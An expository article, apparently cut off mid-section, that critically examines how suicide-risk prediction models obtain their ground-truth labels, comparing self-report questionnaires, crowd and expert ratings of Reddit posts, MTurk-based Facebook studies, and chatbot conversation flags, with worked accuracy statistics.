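# Ground truth in machine-learning prediction of suicide: self-report, crowdsourced samples and clinical validation

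## Suicide risk, suicidal behaviour and the labels used to train models

Machine-learning models of suicide risk are statistical models fitted to data such as medical records, survey answers or social media posts. The aim is to sort new people by how likely they are to have suicidal thoughts, attempt suicide or die by suicide, so that hospitals and clinics can direct help to those who need it most. In *Artificial Intelligence and Suicide Prevention*, Bernert, Hilberg and colleagues (2020) reviewed 87 studies up to late 2018. The earliest they found was published in 1999, and nearly half came from the last three years of the review period.

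To build such a model, researchers need data in which each person has a label recording whether they count as at risk. No test can show, when the label is recorded, who will later die by suicide, so researchers use the information they can get, such as a questionnaire answer or a hospital's diagnosis code. A label that stands in for the outcome they care about, as reported suicidal thoughts might stand in for attempts, is called a proxy label. Whatever label researchers treat as correct when they train or test a model is the model's ground truth, though it can still be wrong.

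### Four outcomes and how common they are

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes official American definitions. Its *About Suicide Prevention* defines suicide as death caused by injuring oneself with the intent to die. In a suicide attempt, a person harms themselves with any intent to end their life and survives. *Self-directed Violence Surveillance* (Crosby, Ortega and Melanson, 2011) gives more technical definitions, which include attempts that caused no injury but could have done, and put acts of preparation in a separate category. Suicidal ideation means thoughts of being dead or of ending one's life, with or without a plan. A plan means the person has begun to work out how to act on those thoughts. Crosby and colleagues count planning as part of ideation, while the main national survey counts plans separately.

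Intent is hard to judge because self-harm without any wish to die can look the same from outside as a suicide attempt. Crosby and colleagues keep an "undetermined" category for cases where intent is unclear from the evidence. They also warn that a person's own view of their intent can change within a few hours.

The four outcomes differ widely in frequency. In the 2025 National Survey on Drug Use and Health, run by the federal Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), 13.9 million American adults (5.3%) reported serious thoughts of suicide in the past year, 4.9 million (1.8%) reported making a plan and 2.3 million (0.9%) reported an attempt (SAMHSA, 2026). Among adolescents aged 12 to 17, the shares were higher, at 10.3%, 5.1% and 2.9%. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026), which uses death certificates, gives a provisional count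 of 48,789 suicides at all ages in 2025. For every death, about 47 adults reported an attempt and about 285 reported serious thoughts.

People who die by suicide differ in sex and age from those who think about suicide or survive suicidal behaviour, so they are not simply the most severe cases within that larger group. As Crosby and colleagues point out, men die by suicide at higher rates than women, while women more often report suicidal thoughts and non-fatal suicidal behaviour. Death rates have traditionally been highest among older adults, whereas non-fatal behaviour is most common among the young. A model that is very good at finding people with suicidal thoughts could therefore still miss many of the people who will die.

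### Five sources of labels

For some labels, researchers ask people to read a text, usually a set of social media posts, and judge whether the writer seems suicidal. Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues (2020) object in *Deep neural networks detect suicide risk from textual facebook posts* that such judgements miss anyone who does not express suicidal feelings online.

Self-report means a person's own answers about their thoughts and behaviour, given without a clinician. The survey rates above are self-report, and so are the labels in studies of crowdsourced samples, which are made up of people whom researchers recruit and pay through online work platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Some people decline to answer or are unsure, and a yes/no label cannot record either response. When SAMHSA added a question for adolescents on self-harm without suicidal intent in 2025, 11.2% said yes, 5.6%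 did not want to say and 2.9% were unsure.

In a structured clinical interview, a trained interviewer asks a fixed set of questions and can probe unclear answers. Interviews take far longer than questionnaires, so researchers sometimes use them to correct a quicker measure. According to SAMHSA's *2025 National Survey on Drug Use and Health (NSDUH) Releases*, the agency had clinicians interview a sample of survey respondents by telephone or video for its estimates of mental illness, though not for those of suicidal behaviour. Statisticians then used those interviews to build a model that estimates mental illness for all adult respondents.

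Some labels come from the diagnosis codes that hospitals and clinics enter in medical records when they treat someone. These codes cover only people who come for treatment, and Crosby and colleagues cite research in which more than half of those who engaged in suicidal behaviour never came for treatment.

Death registration is the only one of the five that records deaths by suicide across a whole population. A coroner or medical examiner still has to decide what the person intended, and the standard of proof varies from place to place.

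Researchers can combine sources by record linkage, which matches study participants to their medical or death records. *Applying Machine Learning Approaches to Suicide Prediction Using Healthcare Data* describes how Simon and colleagues linked the records of seven American health systems to death data, covering almost three million patients and 20 million visits. They found 24,133 suicide attempts and 1,240 deaths in the 90 days after a visit.

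Many studies use proxy labels largely because suicide deaths are rare. The age-adjusted US suicide rate was 13.7 per 100,000 people in 2024, according to KFF's *Suicide Deaths*. At that rate, an online study of 1,000 people would expect about one death every seven years, but it can collect dozens of reports of suicidal thoughts in an afternoon.

### The Columbia scale

Many of the self-report and interview labels come from the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS), a set of questions on suicidal thoughts and behaviour that can be given as an interview or a questionnaire. In 2012 the US Food and Drug Administration declared the scale the standard for measuring suicidal ideation and behaviour in clinical trials, according to *A Unique Suicide Risk Screening Tool*, a page by the scale's makers, the Columbia Lighthouse Project.

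The screening version of the Columbia Lighthouse Project's *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* has six yes/no items. Item one covers a wish to be dead or not to wake up, and item two covers actual thoughts of killing oneself. Items three to five cover whether the person has considered how they might act, has had some intention of acting, and has worked out a plan. Item six covers anything the person has ever done, started to do or prepared to do to end their life. Everyone answers items one, two and six, but only people who answer "yes" to item two answer items three to five. Because item six includes preparation, a "yes" to it does not establish an attempt as the CDC defines one.

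Researchers sometimes change this order, which affects how participants are labelled. Ophir and colleagues showed the later part of the scale, including the question about behaviour, only to participants who had reported ideation in the first part. Someone who had attempted suicide but reported no suicidal thoughts would therefore have gone into the "no risk" group, whereas under the official order they would still have been asked about behaviour.

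Ophir and colleagues also derived two labels from the same answers. They counted participants as at "general risk" if they reported at least a passive wish to be dead, and as at "high risk" if they also reported a method, an intention or a plan. Of 1,002 participants, 361 (36%) met the first definition and 132 (13%) met the second. Neither label shows whether a participant had attempted suicide.

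### Training and testing a classifier

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into categories, here "at risk" and "not at risk". In supervised learning, the most common approach in this field, researchers train the classifier on labelled examples. Ophir and colleagues' study followed the usual steps. Each example consisted of one participant's Facebook posts, which software had turned into a list of numbers, and that participant's label from the questionnaire. The researchers trained the model on 701 users, with an algorithm that repeatedly compared the model's output with the labels and adjusted the model to reduce the difference. They used another 150 users to choose the model's settings and held back the last 151 for the test. In the test, the model received only the posts, and the researchers compared its output with the labels. They ran the whole procedure five times, randomly dividing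 the users again each time.

Testing a model on people kept out of its training data can show whether it has merely memorised its training examples, but not whether the labels are correct. The 151 test users were labelled using the same questionnaire as the 701 training users, so if the questionnaire misclassifies a certain kind of person, a model that repeats the mistake is scored as correct. External validation, which uses data from another setting, is a harder test. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 167 models and found external validation for only 14 of them.

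### Measures of accuracy

Most classifiers produce a score for each person. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a random labelled case gets a higher score than a random non-case. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect ranking yields 1. The simpler of Ophir and colleagues' two models had an AUC of 0.621 for general risk, so it scored the case higher in about 62 of 100 such pairs.

To act on a score, someone must choose a threshold and flag everyone above it. Three further measures then apply. In *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) assume that 0.5% of people die by suicide in the year after leaving a psychiatric hospital. Suppose, for example, that 100,000 people leave hospital, and that a model flags half of those who will die by suicide within the year and 5% of everyone else.

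| | Died by suicide within a year | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 250 | 4,975 | 5,225 |
| Not flagged | 250 | 94,525 | 94,775 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model flags, here 250 of 500, or 50%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag, here 94,525 of 99,500, or 95%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are true cases, here 250 of 5,225, or just under 5%. The model classifies about 94.8% of people correctly, but a model that flagged nobody would classify 99.5% correctly.

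These figures are fairly typical. Across 53 studies, Spittal and colleagues found pooled sensitivities of 45% to 82% and specificities of 91% to 95%. Predictive value depends heavily on how common the outcome is. If the model in the table kept the same sensitivity and specificity in the general population, where Spittal and colleagues put the yearly suicide rate at 0.01%, its predictive value would fall to 0.1%. It would rise to 66% for repeat self-harm among people just treated in hospital for self-harm, where the yearly rate is 16%.

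A study can artificially raise a model's positive predictive value by including a high proportion of cases. Among the studies that Spittal and colleagues list, Cansel's 2023 study in Turkey compared emergency patients who had attempted suicide with healthy controls. Cases made up 45% of its 218 participants, and the predictive value was 83.5%. Bentley's 2025 study in the United States followed 812,114 patients, of whom 0.4% went on to harm themselves, and the predictive value was 2.2%. The two models had almost the same specificity and fairly similar sensitivity, so nearly all of the gap comes from the different proportions of cases. This is a good reason to distrust any predictive value reported without the outcome rate.

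Spittal and colleagues conclude that the models are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. In *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024) respond that critics are too preoccupied with predictive value, that a model should give each person a probability, and that the right threshold depends on the clinical context. They have a point about context. With the model in the table, services would treat about 21 people for each person they reached who would otherwise have died. That ratio could be acceptable for a follow-up phone call but not for compulsory admission. But the probabilities are useful only if they are accurate, and Seyedsalehi and colleagues found that developers had checked this for just 9% of models.

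The two reviews provide little evidence about models whose labels come from online questionnaires. Both exclude models that predict suicidal ideation, and Spittal and colleagues also exclude every study with a self-reported outcome.

### Detecting a present state and predicting a later event

Researchers use the word "predict" for two different tasks. In detection, a model estimates something that is already the case, such as whether a person has suicidal thoughts now, and researchers can collect the label at about the same time as the data. Prediction in the strict sense means estimating whether something will happen later, so researchers must wait for the label. Ophir and colleagues write about predicting suicide risk, but their model performs detection because it uses up to a year of past posts to estimate how the writer answered a questionnaire at the end of that year. Simon and colleagues'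 model makes predictions in the strict sense, since its labels record what happened in the 90 days after a visit.

The field has focused mainly on detection for much of its history. Only 21 of the 87 studies that Bernert and colleagues reviewed followed people forward in time, and most of the others measured everything at a single point. Seyedsalehi and colleagues excluded studies with this single-point design, including those whose models used a history of self-harm as the outcome.

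Detecting current suicidal thoughts is no less important than predicting later behaviour. Someone who is thinking about suicide today deserves help now, whatever happens in the following year, and they are the best source on their own thoughts. But researchers make a mistake when they validate a model against answers about present thoughts and then describe it as a forecast of attempts or deaths. Which of the five kinds of label should count as ground truth depends on what the model is meant to do.

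## Labels made by people reading posts and conversations

The most common alternative to asking people about suicidal thoughts is to have someone else read what they wrote. Chancellor and De Choudhury (2020), in *Methods in predictive techniques for mental health status on social media*, reviewed 75 studies from 2013 to 2018, 22 of them on suicidality. In 27 studies, clinicians, computer scientists or paid crowdworkers judged who had the condition, usually from posts. Twenty-five studies counted people as cases because they belonged to an online community such as a support forum, and 17 because they had publicly said they had the condition. Only 14 used a screening questionnaire, and one used diagnosis codes. Many studies combined two methods, but 33 accepted their first proxy label without further checks. Chancellor and De Choudhury found no study that discussed which kind of label suited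 the condition it examined.

Price probably explains some of this. *How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas* (2022) puts the cost of one crowdworker's judgement of one person at about nine cents, compared with an estimated $5.35 for an expert's.

### The University of Maryland Reddit data

The nine-cent figure comes from the records of a dataset that researchers have reused for eight years. Shing, Nair and colleagues (2018), in *Expert, Crowdsourced, and Machine Assessment of Suicide Risk via Online Postings*, started from a snapshot of public posts up to August 2015 on Reddit, a large anonymous discussion site. They looked for people who had posted in SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum that offers peer support to people who have suicidal thoughts or are worried about someone else. They excluded users with fewer than ten posts across Reddit, then drew 1,097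 at random from the remaining 11,129. Crowdworkers' interest declined before they had rated everyone, and 865 users received enough ratings to keep.

Raters saw only a user's SuicideWatch posts, in batches of up to five, and chose one of four levels:

- No risk: the rater saw no evidence that the person was at risk.
- Low risk: some factors might suggest risk, but the rater didn't really think there was much.
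- Moderate risk: there could be a genuine risk of a suicide attempt.
- Severe risk: the rater believed the person was at high risk of an attempt in the near future.

A user with several batches of posts received the highest rating given to any batch, and raters were instructed never to lower a rating because a later post sounded better. The label therefore reflects the worst moment a user wrote about, even if they later wrote that it had passed.

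Crowdworkers from the platform CrowdFlower first had to agree with the researchers on seven clear examples. Their detailed rubric covered thoughts (including feeling like a burden), feelings such as hopelessness, practical matters such as access to lethal means, and context such as earlier attempts. Four volunteer experts separately rated 245 of the same users: a suicide prevention coordinator for veterans, a co-chair of a national helpline's standards committee, a doctoral student trained in suicide assessment, and a clinician in emergency psychiatry. Two used the rubric, and the other two had only the four definitions and their own training.

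Shing and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. By convention, values above 0.8 count as reliable. The experts averaged 0.81, which the researchers believed was the first demonstration that clinicians could rate suicide risk consistently from social media. The two experts with the rubric agreed more closely (0.84) than the two without it (0.77), but with only two people in each group, the difference could easily be due to the individuals rather than the rubric. The crowdworkers, who had the same rubric, reached only 0.55.

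Here is how the crowd's combined rating compared with the experts' for the 245 users whom both groups rated.

| Experts' rating | Crowd: none | Crowd: low | Crowd: moderate | Crowd: severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 36 |
| Low | 11 | 13 | 20 | 6 | 50 |
| Moderate | 6 | 11 | 47 | 51 | 115 |
| Severe | 1 | 1 | 8 | 34 | 44 |

The two groups chose the same level for 123 users, almost exactly half. Where they differed, the crowd usually gave the higher rating (84 users against 38), which Shing and colleagues describe as erring on the side of caution. That description is fair for the severe category, where the crowd identified 34 of the experts' 44 cases but also raised 62 false alarms. The crowd's "no risk" ratings are less reassuring, because the experts saw some risk in 18 of the 47 users who received them.

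Four clinicians who read the same posts can agree with one another and still be wrong about who will attempt suicide. Shing and colleagues acknowledge that they could not validate the ratings because they had no health records, outcomes or questionnaire answers from the users. They argue that a good model of clinicians' judgement would still be valuable, since much psychiatric diagnosis also relies on clinicians recognising patterns. The analogy is limited because schizophrenia is diagnosed through clinical assessment, whereas a suicide attempt either happens or does not, whatever a clinician expected. Some researchers have since gathered donated posts from people who attempted or died by suicide, but such data are hard to obtain and share.

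### The CLPsych 2019 competition and later reuse

In 2019 the Workshop on Computational Linguistics and Clinical Psychology (CLPsych) ran a competition using the Maryland data, and fifteen teams took part (Zirikly, Resnik and colleagues, 2019, *CLPsych 2019 Shared Task*). The organisers used the crowd's ratings for both training and testing, although they expected the experts' ratings to be closer to the truth. They did this partly so that the training and test labels would match, and partly because they could cheaply buy more crowd ratings for a future round. As a result, 42% of the rated users in the competition were labelled "severe risk", whereas the experts gave that label to 18% of the 245 users they rated.

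The official score was macro F1. An F1 score combines sensitivity and positive predictive value into one number between 0 and 1, and macro F1 averages it over the four levels. With SuicideWatch posts as input, the winning system scored 0.48. Teams did much better on two coarser distinctions, with a best F1 of 0.92 for separating any risk from none and 0.86 for separating moderate or severe risk from the rest. Zirikly and colleagues call this strong performance, but most of the test users were positive on both measures, so a program that flagged all 125 users would have scored 0.85 and 0.78. The winning system also scored 0.78 on the second measure.

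Researchers still use these labels. *Cheap Ways of Extracting Clinical Markers from Texts* (2024) describes a 2024 competition whose organisers added highlighted evidence of risk for 125 of the expert-rated users, and *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) analyses models trained on the crowd's ratings. Papers that reuse the labels have tended to change their meaning. *Analyzing Suicide Risk From Linguistic Features in Social Media* (Lao, Lane and Suominen, 2022) describes them as the estimated likelihood of "dying by suicide", though the raters had judged the risk of an attempt. *An ensemble deep learning technique for detecting suicidal ideation from posts* (Renjith, Abraham and colleagues, 2021) defines "no risk" as "no possibility" of a suicidal tendency, though the original raters had only seen no evidence of one. The model's reported accuracy of 90.3% is a rate of agreement with readers, so it cannot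 support the stronger definition. *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of Suicide Ideation Detection using Deep Learning* (2022) applies each user's rating to every post by that user, so it labels even a harmless post by a "severe risk" user as severe risk.

### Who does the reading

Newer datasets do not necessarily have better-qualified raters. Yang, Leonard and colleagues (2025), in *Detection of Suicidal Risk on Social Media*, assembled 2,999 Reddit posts, 500 of which came with labels from another university. One faculty member and four undergraduates, all in computer science, labelled the other 2,499. Their agreement was 0.56 on Fleiss's kappa, which also corrects for chance. The four psychiatrists in *Characterization of Time-variant and Time-invariant Assessment of Suicidality on Reddit using C-SSRS* (2021) used a similar set of categories, adapted from the Columbia scale, and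 reached 0.88 on one measure of agreement and 0.76 on another. The comparison is rough because the posts and the statistics differ, but like the Maryland results, it suggests that clinical training helps people rate consistently.

Messages about suicide are also hard to label. Liu, Homan and colleagues (2017), in *Learning from various labeling strategies for suicide-related messages on social media*, asked five crowdworkers to sort each of 2,000 tweets that a filter had selected for phrases linked to suicide or distress. All five agreed on only 21% of the tweets, compared with 65% in an earlier study of tweets about jobs. Two experts then labeled the disputed tweets, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.52 (kappa). The classifier that did best in cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the data for testing, was trained only on tweets with unanimous labels.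 Leaving out disputed tweets makes the training data cleaner, but a system in real use will also have to classify ambiguous messages.

Language models can now rate posts too. *ChatGPT for Suicide Risk Assessment on Social Media* (2023) tests ChatGPT as a rater against the Maryland labels. When the crowd's ratings are the ground truth, such a test would penalize a model with better judgement than the crowd wherever the model was right and the crowd was wrong.

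### The circularity objection

If raters label posts by their suicidal wording, a model that detects this wording will score well whether or not it can identify people at risk. Yang and colleagues' definitions come close to labelling by wording. Their lowest level is for posts with "no explicit expression concerning suicide", and each of the other three requires some explicit expression. The model reads the same posts as the raters, and its weighted F1 of 0.75 shows that it can recover much of their rule.

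Ophir and colleagues said such judgements miss people at risk who write nothing about it online. These people count as negatives in both training and testing. Suppose that 40 of 100 people at risk say so online. A model that finds 36 of those 40 and none of the other 60 has a reported sensitivity of 90% but a true sensitivity of 36%. Yang and colleagues write that people with more severe ideation are often less likely to express it openly. They believe their data support this, because few of the posts mention a past attempt. But such posts could equally be rare because attempts are rarer than thoughts, as the national survey found.

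Control groups have the same weakness. Of the studies Chancellor and De Choudhury reviewed, 23 drew their controls at random from the platform and 22 used people who had made no disclosure. The CLPsych competition had 621 controls who had never posted in a mental health forum. If they resembled American adults, about 33 would have had serious thoughts of suicide in the past year.

The objection applies less to the Maryland rubric than to Yang's definitions, because raters could give weight to hopelessness or isolation in someone who never mentioned suicide. One task in the competition partly tested the objection by having teams identify the same at-risk users, now mixed with the controls, from their posts outside SuicideWatch and other mental health forums. The team that won with the SuicideWatch posts also won this task, but its average F1 across the three levels of risk fell from 0.40 to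 0.27. The added controls made the task harder, so the missing wording may not explain the whole drop. The everyday posts still contained some signal, since the best systems scored 0.67 for separating any risk from none, compared with 0.54 for flagging everyone.

### A test on diagnosed patients

Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, tested proxy labels more directly. They trained models on three common kinds of proxy label, then tested them on people with a clinical diagnosis of schizophrenia. Their design is instructive, although their figures don't directly measure how well a model predicts suicide risk.

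For the first label, the researchers treated every follower of a schizophrenia support organisation's Twitter account as a case. The second covered people who had tweeted that they had a diagnosis. For the third, two psychiatrists read each such tweet with the ten posts before it and the ten after, and kept only the people whose statements seemed genuine. Each group had its own matched controls from Twitter. The researchers also recruited 88 patients diagnosed through a structured clinical interview and 55 healthy volunteers, who all provided their Facebook or Twitter archives. They trained one model on each label and a fourth on 80% of the patients and volunteers, then tested all four on the remaining 20 patients and 9 volunteers. Every model used word frequencies and psychological word categories.

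| Source of training labels | AUC on its own kind of data | AUC on the clinical test group | Patients identified (of 20) | Healthy people flagged (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a support account | 0.95 | 0.20 | 2 | 5 |
| Public statement of diagnosis | 0.80 | 0.38 | 12 | 7 |
| Statement checked by psychiatrists | 0.85 | 0.51 | 15 | 8 |
| Clinical diagnosis | 0.76 | 0.82 | 14 | 1 |

The first model performed best on its own data but worst on patients. Its AUC of 0.20 on patients was well below chance, meaning that it usually ranked healthy people above patients. Ernala and colleagues traced this to vocabulary. The model had learned to associate schizophrenia with terms such as "mental health", "illness" and "stigma", which patients seldom used, and to associate swearing with health. As a result, it identified people who talk about schizophrenia rather than people who have it. The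 third model, which used statements checked by psychiatrists, did better but only reached chance.

The exact numbers are imprecise because the test included only 29 people. One more or one fewer volunteer wrongly flagged changes the false alarm rate by 11 percentage points. The proxy models also learned from public tweets, whereas 99% of the posts in the clinical data came from Facebook, largely from private accounts. The fourth model did not face this mismatch. Ernala and colleagues tried to rule out a platform effect by showing that the patients' language on the two sites was very similar (0.98 on a scale where 1 is identical). But by the same kind of measure, the tweets of people who had stated a diagnosis were also 0.98 similar to the patients' posts, and the model trained on those tweets still failed. The measure is evidently too coarse to rule out a platform effect, so the change of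 platform may explain some of the sharp drop in performance.

Even so, the first label closely resembles one used in suicide research, where anyone who posts in SuicideWatch counts as a case for screening. Zirikly and colleagues found that some of the false positives in their competition were people asking for advice about a relative or friend.

### Labels in deployed chatbots

Companies now label conversations on a far larger scale than any of these studies did. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users active in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent. Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025) gives a figure of more than 800 million weekly users, so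 the first estimate comes to about 1.2 million people a week.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) outlines the method. The company wrote detailed guides to what sensitive conversations look like, had outside mental health experts review its definitions, and used an automated system to find matching conversations in real traffic. OpenAI warns that the estimates may change materially and that the system has to accept some false positives to catch enough true cases. It does not report the system's sensitivity or specificity, although small errors matter at this scale. If the system wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 ordinary users, it would produce about 800,000 false cases a week, two thirds of the total.

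The same post reports that clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable, which is different from agreeing on which users were suicidal. These percentages are not corrected for chance. If raters approved of half the replies, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and 71% to 77% would correspond to a kappa of roughly 0.42 to 0.54. OpenAI does not describe comparing its flags with users' later attempts or deaths, or with their own answers to a questionnaire.

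In July 2026, two professors repeated the estimate more loosely in a Tampa Bay Times opinion piece, *GenAI can contribute to suicidal desires*. They wrote that more than 1.2 million people a week engage with ChatGPT about "their suicidal thoughts or mental distress", but OpenAI's 0.15% covered only signs of planning or intent. In a later post about context in sensitive conversations, OpenAI wrote that recognising risk that only becomes clear over time is a "difficult, long-term challenge".

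Much of this criticism does not apply when the labels are used for triage. Forum moderators and chatbots have to identify which messages need a careful answer now, so the text is the right thing to label. If someone writes that they intend to end their life, the right response does not depend on whether they would later have made an attempt. Someone asking how to help a suicidal friend is a false positive for a model of personal risk, but they need a careful answer too. Zirikly and colleagues had this kind of triage in mind when they adopted their two coarser measures from earlier competitions. OpenAI uses its labels in a similar way, to route conversations, where a false alarm does little harm. In September 2025, it was beginning to send conversations with signs of acute distress to models that apply its safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT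 for teens and people in crisis* (2025).

Missed messages are the more serious error in triage. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that ChatGPT has let through content it should have blocked, usually because a classifier underestimated its severity. Developers can find and correct such errors without outcome data by having clinicians reread a sample of conversations, including ones the system did not flag. But they cannot learn from rereading how likely the writer is to attempt suicide next month, or whether a user who never raises the subject is safe. For that they need information from outside the text, and the easiest way to get some is to ask the person.

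## Models trained on crowdworkers' answers to suicide questionnaires

Crowdsourcing platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) let researchers survey many people cheaply. Workers fill in a suicide questionnaire, which supplies the labels, and let researchers download their posts or pictures as the model's input. The model can't score well just by learning the wording that raters look for, because nobody read the posts to make the labels.

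Three studies trained models to predict crowdworkers' answers to suicide questionnaires from their tweets (2016), Facebook posts (2020) and Facebook images (2023). All three found some predictive value, though less than their abstracts suggest.

### Tweets from 135 workers

For *Validating Machine Learning Algorithms for Twitter Data Against Established Measures of Suicidality* (2016), Braithwaite, Giraud-Carrier and colleagues paid frequent Twitter users on MTurk 30 to 50 cents to complete a survey of about ten minutes. They accepted only workers with more than 500 completed tasks and an approval rate above 95%. After exclusions, 135 of 600 potential participants remained. In the larger of two rounds, 251 of 489 provided no data (the researchers suspect that most were bots) and 46 failed at least two of five attention checks. Another 17 entries came from five people who had taken the survey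 repeatedly, sometimes with different answers. Most of the other exclusions in that round were for unusable Twitter accounts.

Participants counted as suicidal if they scored above the cut-off on a four-question screening tool for suicidal symptoms, which 17 did and 118 did not. The researchers took each person's latest 200 tweets and used software to measure the share of words in 88 categories, such as family, anger and religion. They then trained a decision tree, which sorts people through a series of threshold questions, such as whether more than 0.24% of their words are religious. To test it, they left out one participant at a time, trained on the other 134 and classified the one left out.

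Braithwaite and colleagues report 92% accuracy and conclude that people at high risk "can be easily differentiated". The results don't support "easily", because the decision tree missed eight of the 17 suicidal participants. It also wrongly flagged 3 of the other 118. By the researchers' own calculation, calling everyone non-suicidal would have been right 87.4% of the time, and the model classified only six more people correctly than that. With only 17 cases, the true sensitivity could plausibly lie between about 31% and 74%.

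The published tree first splits people by how much they used words about achievement. Of the 73 who used the most, only one was suicidal. Among the other 62, four of the 40 who used more religious words were suicidal, as were twelve of the remaining 22. The tree then splits on words about motion, space and time. It has no split on death or emotional intensity, although Braithwaite and colleagues suggest that it first rules people out by achievement and then rules them in by those two themes. With 88 word categories and 17 suicidal people, some category is likely to separate the two groups by luck, and the researchers sensibly ask others to repeat the work with people recruited elsewhere.

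The tweets also cover very different lengths of time. The study admitted anyone who averaged at least two posts a month. At that rate, 200 tweets would take more than eight years, while a heavy user might write that many in a week. For some participants, the study therefore compared present symptoms with language from years earlier.

### Facebook posts from 1,002 workers

Ophir and colleagues worked on a larger scale and screened their data more thoroughly. They recruited 2,685 MTurk workers, then removed 236 with suspicious internet addresses, 464 who failed attention checks and 335 with no Facebook posts. They also dropped everyone with fewer than ten posts in the year, which left 1,002. *The Turker Blues* (Ophir, Sisso and colleagues, 2019), a study of depression among MTurk workers, appears to describe the same recruitment. It reports that workers were paid $2 and that the median completion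 time for the survey was 8.3 minutes.

In that one sitting, participants answered the Columbia scale and seven other questionnaires, which covered depression, anxiety, brooding, worry, loneliness, satisfaction with life and personality. The researchers trained a simple model to predict the suicide label directly from a person's posts. They used the extra answers to train a second, "multi-task" model, which also estimated the person's personality, then their loneliness, worry and similar problems, then their depression and anxiety, and used those estimates to predict the suicide label.

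| Model | AUC for general risk (361 people) | AUC for high risk (132 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.621 | 0.629 |
| Multi-task | 0.746 | 0.697 |

The multi-task model is clearly better on these figures. But it did worse on people who reported a method, an intention or a plan than on the broader group, most of whom had reported only thoughts. If it had learned something specific to suicide, one might expect the more serious cases to be easier to identify.

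Ophir and colleagues examined 33 people whom the model had correctly placed at general risk. Their posts contained 72 uses of "suicide", "kill" and "die" in various forms, but only one directly concerned suicide. The rest were remarks such as "my back is killing me". This group's most typical words were negative, including swear words and words for distress, pain and illness. People whom the model correctly classed as not at risk wrote more about love, family, celebrations and God. This is good evidence that the model didn't depend on explicit statements, and so avoided the circularity of labels made by reading posts. It also suggests that the model mostly picked up general unhappiness and ill health.

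### Images from the same recruits

Badian, Ophir and colleagues (2023), in *A Picture May Be Worth a Thousand Lives*, started with the same 2,685 recruits but used their Facebook images instead. They kept 841 people with at least 39 images each. The 92 people (10.9%) who answered "yes" to any of the last four questions on the Columbia scale counted as "high risk".

The method used CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image, with 24 short captions such as "a photo of a sad person" and "a photo of a family". It averaged each caption's scores over all of a person's images, and a logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) estimated the label from the 24 averages. The average AUC was 0.720. Two less interpretable versions did worse. The version using CLIP's raw description of each image reached 0.696, and the version using an older image-recognition model reached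 0.623.

High-risk participants posted darker and more negative images, more group selfies and fewer family photos. They also posted more photos of friends, which the researchers had not expected.

With an AUC of 0.720, the model performs better than chance but would be a weak screening tool. *Is it possible to detect suicide risk on social media?* (García-Martínez, López-del Hoyo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 18 studies, lists the model's sensitivity as 52%, its specificity as 83% and its positive predictive value as 30%. If 2% of users were at high risk, roughly the share of American adults who report making a suicide plan in a given year, only about 6% of the people flagged would be true cases at the same sensitivity and specificity.

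The post and image studies drew on the same round of recruitment and the same questionnaire answers, so they also don't independently confirm each other. *Bored to death* (Lissak, Ophir and colleagues, 2024) used essentially the same Facebook sample, with 1,006 users, to look for new risk factors. Any problem with those answers would affect all three papers.

### Narrow intervals from small test groups

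Ophir and colleagues tested each version of their model on 151 people, of whom about 20 were at high risk. Badian and colleagues' test groups had 207 people, with about 23 at high risk. Yet both studies report very narrow 95% confidence intervals. For high risk, the intervals are 0.690 to 0.707 in Ophir and colleagues' study and 0.716 to 0.724 in Badian and colleagues' study.

The intervals are narrow because Badian and colleagues calculated them for the average result over 1,000 random splits of their 841 participants into training and test groups. Each split reuses the same 92 high-risk people. Using 100,000 splits would shrink the intervals to a tenth of their width without adding data on anyone new. The intervals reflect only how much the results vary between splits, but anyone hoping to use the model needs to know how much they would vary with a different sample of people.

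A standard formula gives a better idea of an AUC's uncertainty. The right-hand column below is based on the generous assumption that the researchers tested every participant exactly once.

| Multi-task or image model | Published interval | Interval allowing for the luck of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Posts, general risk | 0.727 to 0.765 | 0.71 to 0.78 |
| Posts, high risk | 0.690 to 0.707 | 0.64 to 0.75 |
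| Images, high risk | 0.716 to 0.724 | 0.66 to 0.78 |

All three results remain well above chance, but the image model's lead over its closest rival, 0.720 against 0.696, is much less certain than the published test suggests. Badian and colleagues report a t statistic of 11.4 for that difference, which would be overwhelming if the 1,000 splits were separate experiments, but they are not. Because both versions classified the same people, the comparison between them is somewhat more precise than the wide intervals imply, though only a new sample could settle whether the image model is better.

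García-Martínez and colleagues rated the analysis in both studies as having a low risk of bias. That rating seems too lenient about the intervals.

### The comparison with fifty years of research

Ophir and colleagues compare their results with five decades of earlier research, which they say had produced AUCs of only 0.56 to 0.58. Those figures come from Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues' *Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (2017), which pooled 365 studies.

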